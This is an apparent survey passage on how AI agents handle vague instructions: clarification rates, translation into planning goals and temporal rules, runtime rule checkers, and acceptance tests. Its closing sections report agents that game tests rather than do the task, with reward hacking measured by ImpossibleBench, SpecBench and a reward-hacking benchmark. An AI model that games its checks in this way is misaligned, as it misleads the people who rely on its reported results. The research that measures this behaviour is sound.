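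The formula ¬written U approved forbids the reply about the stolen card and permits the telephone call. A model that reads the clerk's sentence together with the customer's message may get both cases right, because it can consider facts and purposes that no programmer listed. In such cases the user benefits from not having a fixed condition.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *LHAW*, where they deleted details from tasks that agents could otherwise handle. On SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96 percent of the original tasks at least once in three tries. It still solved 79 percent of the shortened versions, and giving it a tool for asking the user questions did not improve this result. The surrounding code probably supplied much of what the instructions left out.

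Agents did much worse on tasks from a simulated software company. Of 233 shortened versions, agents reliably inferred the missing detail in only 15. They sometimes succeeded in 54 and always failed in 146. The other 18 had become different tasks that made sense as they stood. These proportions are weak evidence about everyday instructions, because Pu and colleagues prioritized removing details that seemed both critical and hard to guess.

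*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task together rarely asked about ambiguous references. They acted on an assumption instead, although some of the ambiguities caused confusion later. Language models sometimes asked a targeted question straight away.

### Whether agents notice gaps and ask

An agent that interprets its instructions also needs to recognise when they don't give it enough information. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often in 60 to 80 percent of cases. But when told to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 percent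 of the ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie conclude that models detect the ambiguity but don't show it. That may overstate what the models can detect, because most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of the apparent detection is only a tendency to say "ambiguous". The models were also fairly old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had no tools.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents. It took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, each ran in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A program checked each run against the full original task. The figures are percentages of runs.

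| Gap in the instructions | Task completed | Constraints kept | Both | Agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

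Agents asked most often about missing goals, which hold up the work, and least often about missing constraints, which don't. The zero in the last row should be interpreted cautiously, because the program held agents to restrictions that nobody had told them about. In one task, agents created a storage bucket correctly but also read a packet of root credentials. A careful employee might have left the packet alone without being told, but other hidden restrictions may have been impossible to guess.

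Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent for missing goals, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent for missing constraints, because few agents had asked about them.

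Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that agents respond to some gaps in instructions much more than to others. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action and identified its target, and in whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but vagueness about the action had no consistent effect. The stakes made little difference, with agents acting in 65.5 percent of low-impact runs and 64.0 percent of high-impact runs.

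Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an unclear target gives the agent a concrete question to ask, such as which branch the user means, while high stakes do not point to any missing fact. If this is right, the refund agent would probably ask for a missing order number but would not ask whether a receipt counts as writing.

When the agent acted without asking, the share of runs in which it took the right action and no others fell from 67.9 percent with a fully named target to 8.6 percent with the least clear one. The abstract's range of 55.8 to 67.8 percent for runs that crossed a boundary covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27 to 46 percent. Ji and colleagues used mostly small models and switched off the usual confirmation prompts, so supervised agents may do better.

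The harness also affects how often agents ask. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8 percent of runs in the Codex coding harness and 10.5 percent in OpenCode. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, one harness averaged 26.6 percent and the other three averaged between 8.5 and 10.7 percent.

Some gaps in an instruction are not visible in its text. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for agents that search the web and write research reports. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13 to 18 percent of the most heavily shortened questions, and two other agents did so on 2 percent or less. The resulting reports covered much less of what the original questions required, although their citations were no less accurate.

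In one case, Wen and colleagues removed the mention of tonsil surgery from a question about a drug for bleeding, and the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs. The shortened question still seemed complete, so even an attentive reader had no reason to suspect a gap. Low asking rates in their experiment may therefore partly reflect gaps that nobody could have noticed. Pu and colleagues tried to filter out such cases, for example a request for users aged 18 to 34 that becomes a request for all users when the age range is removed.

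When agents do ask, the answers can help a lot. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user about missing details. On 100 shortened tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47 percent without the tool and 78 percent with it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that interaction improved performance on underspecified software repairs by up to 74 percent.

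Questions also take up the user's time, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that unnecessary ones add irrelevant information to the agent's context. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one test that the user was waiting to help, and in another that the user was a busy executive. Across 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The waiting user's answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points and the executive's by 16.7, so the 142 extra questions added about 9 points.

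Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026), prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li and colleagues instead train models with two rewards. One is higher when the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable, and the other depends on whether the model asks about ambiguous queries and answers clear ones. This training needs examples labelled with the correct answer and with whether the query is ambiguous. The automatic receipt has no such label until the clerk decides whether it counts as writing.

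## Translating instructions into formal goals and runtime rules

Even if the clerk decides that an automatic receipt does not count as writing to the customer, someone must still translate the instruction into a form that code can evaluate. Several research groups use a language model for this. The model receives the clerk's sentence and a list of the facts and actions defined in the software, and it returns a formula. A parser checks the formula's grammar. Then a planner searches for actions that would make the formula true, or a monitor compares it with what the agent does. The parser, planner and monitor are ordinary code, and none of them uses the clerk's sentence, so they can't detect a grammatical formula that has the wrong meaning.

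### The refund as a planning goal

For achievement goals, the usual target is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, explain, a PDDL task has two files. The domain file defines the predicates and the actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. If an expert has already written the rest, the model only has to supply the goal:

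```
(:goal (and (delivery-known order4417)
            (refunded order4417)))
```

The parser checks that both predicates and the order exist. The planner returns a two-step plan to look up the parcel and pay the refund.

The ban on writing is missing, because a goal in basic PDDL describes only the state at the end of the plan. If the clerk also wanted the customer to get a letter, the model could add `approved` and `written` to the goal, but the planner might then put the letter before the approval. An expert could make `approved` a precondition of the writing action, but that changes the domain file and so imposes the rule on every order.

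### The ban as a temporal rule, and a wrong version of it

Temporal logic can state the order directly. With W for the weaker "until", the ban is ¬written W approved. But a model might first paraphrase the instruction as "a letter needs finance's approval" and then write □(written → ◇approved), "whenever the agent has written, finance eventually approves". The two formulas agree on most runs, if an approval stays in force once finance has given it:

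| Run | ¬written W approved | □(written → ◇approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on Tuesday, letter on Wednesday | true | true |
| No approval and no letter | true | true |
| Letter, and never an approval | false | false |
| Letter on Tuesday, approval on Wednesday | false | true |

Every run that satisfies the right formula also satisfies the wrong one, so a programmer who tests the wrong formula only on good runs will never find the mistake. The wrong formula also can't be used to block the letter, because when the agent is about to write on Tuesday, finance could still approve on Wednesday, so a monitor finds no violation.

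### Well-formed, solvable and faithful

A formula that mistranslates an instruction can still parse, and an agent can satisfy it. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) calls a generated problem *parsable* if it follows the syntax, *solvable* if a planner can process it, and *equivalent* if it matches a reference solution in structure and meaning. Only equivalence measures whether the translation is faithful to the instruction.

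A planner catches some errors. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists missing objects, inconsistent predicates and incomplete initial facts among the faults that make a problem invalid or unsolvable. But in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Silveira and Martins (2026) found that a problem can parse and have a solution while misstating the initial state, the objects or the goal. They also found that scores for parsing and solvability can differ substantially from scores for correctness.

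Faithfulness is harder to measure because it requires a correct answer for comparison. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark with 145,918 planning problems, turns the generated problem and the reference into graphs, computes what each goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4o got 24.8 percent right.

The comparison becomes less certain when the model is free to choose its own names for the facts. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a language model to judge any answer that does not match the reference exactly. The resulting accuracy figure depends partly on that judge.

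### How accurate are planning goals?

In *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested how well variants of GPT-3.5 translate instructions into planning goals, using stacks of coloured blocks and household tasks. With fully explicit instructions, the models were right 99 to 100 percent of the time. When the instructions listed each stack from top to bottom or from bottom to top, accuracy fell to 52 percent, mostly because the models reversed the top-to-bottom lists. For instructions to move a key chain to "the box with two books", accuracy was 96 percent, but it fell to 74 percent with three books.

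Some goals were acceptable to a planner but surprising to a person. When told to put one book next to another, the models wrote a goal that moved both books, unless the instruction said to leave the second one alone. When asked to put two oranges on a table in a world without oranges, they invented two. A parser can reject an invented object if the model writes only the goal. In LLM+P, which Balyo and colleagues cite and which dates from the same year, the model writes the whole planning problem, so the model can declare the oranges too.

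Models have since become accurate at translating short goals. Balyo and colleagues collected 90 goals from staff at their company, more than half of them written by people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be translated, for example because the domain lacked a suitable predicate, and the correct answer for these was to say so. Six models from 2025 answered 92 to 96 percent of the goals correctly, and only one of their 540 answers had invalid syntax.

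In more than half of the remaining errors, the model wrote a formal goal for a request that could not be expressed as one. This seems the most worrying kind of mistake for a shop. If the domain has a predicate for "the bank accepted the payment" but none for "the money arrived", a model trained to be helpful will use the first in place of the second. An earlier prompt produced many more such errors, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

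Some models still struggle with syntax when they have to write more than the goal. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a model writes PDDL and repairs it step by step. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced an executable plan for 89.6 percent of problems, while Llama 4 Scout produced valid syntax for only 6.6 percent and often repeated the same failed edit until its budget ran out. The 89.6 percent includes any executable plan, whether or not it did what the text asked.

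### How accurate are temporal formulas?

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for temporal logic. Lang2LTL translated commands for robots in environments it had not seen before, while nl2spec let the user correct the model's first attempt at a formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) compares a newer system with Lang2LTL and with general models that received five examples:

| System | Well-formed | Faithful |
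|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| Lang2LTL | 41.2% | 2.1% |

The new system also checks that some run can satisfy the formula and that the formula is not trivial. About 86 percent of its outputs passed every check, but roughly two thirds of those still had the wrong meaning. The general models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

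Small models show a similar gap. In *LTLGuard* (2026), retrieving examples and forcing the output to follow the grammar raised Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas from 10 to 93 percent, but only 38.5 percent were correct in meaning.

These figures are much lower than the 92 to 96 percent for planning goals, partly because Balyo and colleagues gave the model a fixed list of predicates and asked only about final states. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that accuracy drops severely when a system must also connect the words to facts in a particular world. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as formulas became larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. A short sentence with "until" and "unless" may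 therefore be harder to translate than a long list of places to visit.

### Confirming a formula

The clerk knows what the instruction meant, so the obvious safeguard is to ask the clerk to check the translation, as nl2spec did with its users. But few clerks can read temporal logic, and *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which even experts had trouble formalising requirements.

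It would be easier to show the clerk a run described in plain words and ask about it: "The agent writes on Tuesday and finance approves on Wednesday. Is that allowed?" The answer exposes the wrong formula without requiring the clerk to read any logic. The run must be one on which the candidate formulas disagree, and a program can search for one if the model supplies several candidates. The search will not find a mistake that every candidate contains.

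Anand and colleagues automate a similar test. One model translates a company manual into formal rules. Another writes sample runs from the same manual and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares the rules' verdicts with the labels and sends any disagreements to the first model, which can revise a rule or contest a label. A third model settles the remaining disagreements. Final agreement is some evidence that the rules are correct, but Anand and colleagues do not claim that it is proof. Claude Opus 5 played all the roles in their experiments, so one misreading of the manual could easily affect both the rules and the labels.

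A programmer can also avoid translation by writing the constraints directly in terms of the agent's tools and their arguments, as in *AgentLTL* (2026). This prevents the model from making translation mistakes, but the programmer still has to understand what the clerk meant.

### Rules that code checks before a tool call

A standing constraint needs no plan, only a rule that filters the agent's tool calls. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a list of predicates to check, and a response. In this language the clerk's ban could look like this:

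```
rule @wait_for_finance
trigger SendMessage
check
    !finance_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the agent tries to send a message, the harness pauses the call and runs the function `finance_approved`. If the function returns false, the harness asks the user whether to go ahead. It could instead run a predefined action, have the model reconsider, or end the whole run. Ending the run would prevent the early letter but might also leave the refund unpaid.

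The rule is stored outside the conversation, so compaction cannot remove it, and the harness applies it to the two-hundredth call just as it did to the first. But the function should look for the approval in finance's own records, because if it searches the conversation instead, a bad summary can still make it return the wrong result.

Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on a simulated household robot. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

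Wang and colleagues also gave a coding agent risky requests, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected these themselves and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. Checking the predicates took under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25 seconds for a typical run, not counting the time a person spends on each flagged program.

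Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87 percent of the risky code. Some of the rules were valid but had the wrong meaning. The model turned a guideline against pouring liquids where this could do harm into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A rule about lit candles did not check whether the candle was lit.

### Auditing the rules

Handwritten checks can be just as wrong, but they can also improve an agent's results. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short functions for the airline tasks in tau2-bench, where the booking tools accept changes that the company's policy forbids. Each function reads the database and either allows a call or rejects it with a reason. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and the share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent.

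Reddy and colleagues then compared every blocked call with the benchmark's expected actions. The rule on cancellations had blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The rule on baggage had blocked 42, of which 40 should have gone through. Ordinary code repeats such an error every time, but this makes the error easy to find in an audit.

The cancellation rule was most useful against customers who lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the rules and in at most one of 16 without them. The rules helped because the cancellation check depends only on the booking, not on what the customer says.

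Such checks made no measurable difference in the retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes. They also work only if the database contains the answer, so they are much better suited to checking whether finance has approved than whether a message would upset the customer. And an agent may not know what to do after a rejection. In one airline task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same rule and failed all five attempts.

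### Blocking a call and refusing "done"

A rule that only permits or denies the next call can require approval before a refund, but it cannot make the agent pay the refund once it is approved. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) criticizes policies without temporal operators for this limitation. *MENTOR* addresses it by compiling temporal rules into a graph, much like a reward machine without the rewards. Each node records what the agent still has to do and which calls would break a rule.

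If the refund agent tried to write first, the harness would block the call, quote the rule and suggest asking finance. If the agent asked finance and then called `done`, the harness would reject the call because the refund was still outstanding. This check restores much of what a success condition did in a classical agent, but after a preset number of calls the harness lets the agent finish anyway.

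Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five runs. On four sets of office, game, retail and airline tasks, this rate rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and by 3 to 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smallest gain is well within the margin of error.

They also compared their system, MENTOR, with AgentSpec, using rules from their own translation process for both. With the open model Gemma 4, success on the office tasks was 51 percent without any rules, 62 percent with AgentSpec and 72 percent with MENTOR. On the retail tasks it was 16, 19 and 40 percent. The difference is partly because agents under the other systems often repeated a blocked call, since they weren't told what to do instead. Neither the graph nor the rules cover the agent's ordinary replies, so an agent chatting with the customer could promise the refund without making a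 tool call.

### Connecting predicates to observations

A correct formula is of little use if the program cannot determine whether `refunded` is true. Many tools reply in sentences, so MENTOR uses a second language model to turn each reply into one of a few fixed labels. A wrong label causes errors in the check, as it does in a reward machine. *Sapien* (2026), a language for rules about permitted sequences of calls, also uses a model to evaluate predicates that need judgement.

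A reply can also be accurate but incomplete. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company system in which assigning a device to an employee silently raises the device's priority. A later transfer breaks a policy, although it appears to be allowed based on everything the agent has seen. The paper's harness, E-Ledger, compiles the policy into code that can allow a call, block it, or request more evidence first.

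On 20 test tasks, this made agents safer but not always more useful. The share of tasks in which GPT-5.6 Terra broke no rules rose from 75 to 100 percent, but the share it completed fell from 55 to 35 percent. The share it completed without breaking a rule stayed at 35 percent. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that share rose from 25 to 50 percent.

Gao and colleagues then let the system run experiments to discover the hidden side effects and store them as rules about the world. The share of tasks completed safely rose to between 65 and 80 percent, depending on the model. With GLM-5.3 Flash it was 75 percent, which fell to 70 percent (one task fewer) without the code that checks the policy and to 40 percent (seven fewer) without the learned side effects. The second drop is much larger, though there were too few tasks for the exact sizes to mean much.

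## Acceptance tests written before or during the work

Programmers have long stated goals as code without using temporal logic or a planning language. They write an *acceptance test*, a short program that compares the result of the work with what somebody wanted. If the shop owes the customer 80 for order 4417, two tests for the clerk's instruction could look like this:

```python
def test_refund_arrived():
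    assert bank.credited(order=4417) == 80

def test_no_early_letter():
    approved_at = finance.approval_time(order=4417)
    for letter in mail.sent(order=4417):
        assert approved_at is not None and letter.time > approved_at
```

An `assert` line makes the test fail if the condition after it is false. The first test fails on Monday, before the agent has done anything, and should pass once the money has arrived. It is an achievement condition that a machine can run. The second test passes on Monday because there are no letters yet, and it should keep passing. Programmers call this a *regression test*, and it works like a maintenance condition, except that it is checked only when somebody runs it.

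A regression test therefore samples a condition that should always hold. How much time one run covers depends on how much history the records keep. The mail log keeps every letter, so a single run on Friday checks the whole week. A test that the shop's account balance is at least 100 checks only the current balance, so running it every evening would miss a dip at noon. Software tests also sample the inputs. For example, a function that should sort any list may be tested on only five lists.

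### Who writes the tests

The user can supply the tests, as in SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real bugs used in several experiments above. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has tests that fail on the original code and pass after a correct repair, along with regression tests that pass both before and after. An agent solves a problem only if all of these tests pass. The programmers who fixed the bugs wrote the tests.

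Someone who can't write Python can still answer questions about examples. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which has a model write several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs the tests on the programs, ranks the tests, and shows the user the top one. If the user accepts the test, TiCoder discards the programs that fail it. If the user rejects it, TiCoder discards the programs that pass. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a later version that also lets the user answer "undefined" when the program should never receive the test's input.

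*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists, which leaves open whether duplicates count. When the user rejects a test that keeps duplicates, the programs that keep them are ruled out. The refund is similarly ambiguous if the clerk never mentioned postage. TiCoder could resolve this with the question, "The goods cost 80 and the postage 5. Should the customer get 85?" But the question may never come up if all the candidate programs refund the postage, as can also happen in a search through candidate formulas.

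*CodeT* (2022) chooses a program without asking the user. A model writes many programs and many tests, and CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It ranks a group higher the more programs it contains and the more tests they pass, then returns one program from the top group. If six of ten refund programs pass the same eight tests, and the other four each pass a different small set, CodeT returns one of the six.

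This works if wrong programs tend to fail in different ways, which CodeT explicitly assumes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that such programs often share a fault. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures had the same root cause. For another, many programs used the same slow method and failed on the same large inputs. When most programs make the same mistake, the largest group may be the wrong one. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) still uses this kind of agreement, but also uses it to discard bad tests.

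*SWT-Bench* (2024) has agents write tests that reproduce a reported bug. Such a test counts only if it fails before the known repair and passes after it. It must fail first because a test that passes before the work starts is no evidence that the agent did anything. Similarly, classical agents were not supposed to pursue a goal whose condition was already true.

The researchers also used the agents' tests as a filter, keeping only repairs that made a previously failing test pass. This doubled the agents' precision, the share of the remaining repairs that were correct. The filter can't increase the number of problems solved, because it only removes repairs, and it may remove correct ones that came with a bad test.

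### Do an agent's own tests raise its success rate?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. When the choice to write tests was left to the models, GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4 percent of the problems and solved 71.8 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent.

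These models differ in much more than their testing habits, so Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions, asking two models to write new test files and telling two others not to. Each model attempted the same 500 problems as before.

| Model | New instruction | Problems where the agent changed its habit as asked | Solved, before → after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93% | 359 → 359 | +9% |
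| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 37% | 371 → 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68% | 317 → 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 75% | 300 → 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in solved problems is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's unchanged total hides 27 newly solved problems and 27 newly failed ones.

The experiment doesn't show that tests are useless. For Kimi, the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points from not writing tests, which would matter to most users. The agents could also still run the repository's existing tests or try things out on the command line, so the experiment measured only the effect of writing new test files. Each agent attempted each problem only once per instruction, and some runs used different versions of the harness.

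The contents of the agents' test files may help explain the small effect. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that print a value and only 5 assertions. Code evaluates the condition in an assertion, but the model has to decide whether a printed value is right, so a test file full of print statements contains hardly any goal conditions.

Wrong tests can also do harm. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) found that, in some experiments with web applications, mistaken verdicts led the developing agent to make unnecessary repairs and use up its feedback budget before it reached the real defects.

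### Tests that fail correct work

Tests written by human programmers have faults too. For the February 2026 audit, OpenAI chose 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent of the problems.

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details that the description didn't mention. One problem is to make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name from the original repair, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests check its behaviour.

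In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for functionality that nobody had asked for. The tests for one mathematical function came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one of them. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults. For order 4417, a narrow test would check for a card refund and fail a correct bank transfer. A wide test would also require a new shipping label.

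The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed. Even if every other problem is sound, though, 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the full set of 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated 5 to 10 percent.

Some agents pass faulty tests because they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing such a test isn't evidence that the agent understood the request.

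OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a human judged 200 of these broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

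Some of these faults make a task easier to pass. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the fault the engineers chose most often was tests that cover too little and let incomplete work pass. The best models had by then reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent, which leaves about 144 failed tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them.

### Tests that pass inadequate work

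METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human judgement twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects. It passed tests written by the projects' own programmers in 38 percent of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found that none could be merged into the project without substantial further work.

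Four of these 15 submissions passed all the tests, but one of the four still didn't do what the task required. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers needed for the whole task. This average covers only four submissions, and it is rough because the people who estimated it did not maintain the projects.

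In the second, stronger study, METR (2026) had four active maintainers review 296 agent submissions to three projects in SWE-bench Verified, without telling them whether a person or an agent had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted in the past, and would have merged only 68 percent of them, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or strictness. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would still reject roughly half of the agents' submissions that had passed the tests.

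The maintainers rejected some submissions for their style or for not following the project's conventions. The benchmark's tests do not measure either, and a user who only wants a working program may not mind. Other submissions broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, and tests are supposed to catch both of these faults.

The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to the review, whereas human contributors usually revise their work, so METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. Still, the gap means that code can pass all the tests without being acceptable to the maintainers, so a user who wants code they would accept needs more than passing tests.

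### When the agent writes both the work and the test

Suppose the refund agent treats the bank's "accepted" as a completed refund, both in its program and in the test it writes for that program. The test then passes before the refund is complete. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a correlated failure, in which the work and the test agree because both come from the same misreading of the request. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to cheat.

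An agent can also understand the request correctly but test only the cases it thought of. The other cases may work for now, but a later change can break them without making any test fail.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much faulty code influences the tests written after it. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for three collections of programming problems, and kept only programs with a fault that was fairly hard to find. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code found 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests they wrote independently of the code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

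So the order of work matters, but even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults. This is partly because Konstantinou and colleagues excluded every program that failed more than half of the reference tests.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports results for newer models. Each model wrote test suites from a specification alone. The researchers then ran the suites on a correct human-written program and on incorrect programs that the same model had written for the same request.

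| Model that wrote the tests | Correct human program passes | Wrong program by the same model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 17% |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the model's own wrong programs were more likely to pass its tests than correct programs written by a person. One would expect this if a model repeats its own assumptions in its tests. The comparison is not exact, because the second column covers only the 7 to 20 software projects in which the model had produced a wrong program. For GPT-5.6, the uncertainty is large enough that the true order could be reversed. Some human programs may also have failed because of details the specification left open, like the function name in OpenAI's audit.

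A test can also be too weak to catch a fault. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) found that between 8 and 14 percent of the agents' tests and 11 percent of the human programmers' were vacuous, passing without checking anything of substance. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are more likely to add mocks, which are artificial stand-ins for real components. A mock bank lets the shop test its software without moving money, but the test can't detect when the real bank replies differently.

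Some systems let the agent revise the test as well as the program. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes the tests first and then the program, and it may change either if a test fails. This is sensible when the test is wrong, as the figures above suggest it often is. But the test is no longer a fixed goal condition, because the agent that has to meet it can also rewrite it.

Having a second agent write the tests reduces the correlation only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's misreading. *Who Verifies the Builder?* therefore warns against showing the second agent the first one's code, explanations or tests. Two agents running on the same model may still make the same mistake because they share training. For the refund, the second agent should get the clerk's words and access to the bank's records, but not the program that waits for "accepted".

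### Agents that satisfy the test and not the task

An agent may also understand the task and still put passing the test first. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the description. It is as if the clerk had asked for a refund of 80 and the test required 90. The instructions were to follow the description, so an agent that obeyed them could not pass.

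GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench problems in which one expected result was wrong, and 54 percent of those in which the tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong result, it passed 2.9 percent. These rates don't show how often an agent would cheat in everyday work, where it can usually pass honestly.

Other benchmarks use tasks that agents can solve properly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents visible tests for each feature of a program and withheld other tests that combined the features. Every leading agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this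 gap to measure reward hacking, but it probably includes ordinary errors, since an agent that worked honestly but made mistakes in combining the features would also score lower on the hidden tests.

The simplest protection is to write the tests before the work starts and not let the agent change them. Zhong and colleagues found that this kept performance on ordinary problems high and was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, but it didn't eliminate violations. Hiding the tests reduced violations to nearly zero but also lowered performance on ordinary problems. An agent can't learn from a hidden test that a function must be named `get_annotation`. As a compromise, SpecBench gives the agent feedback from some tests and judges its work by others.

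Agents also need a way to object to a test, because the test itself may be wrong. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a problem for a person, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

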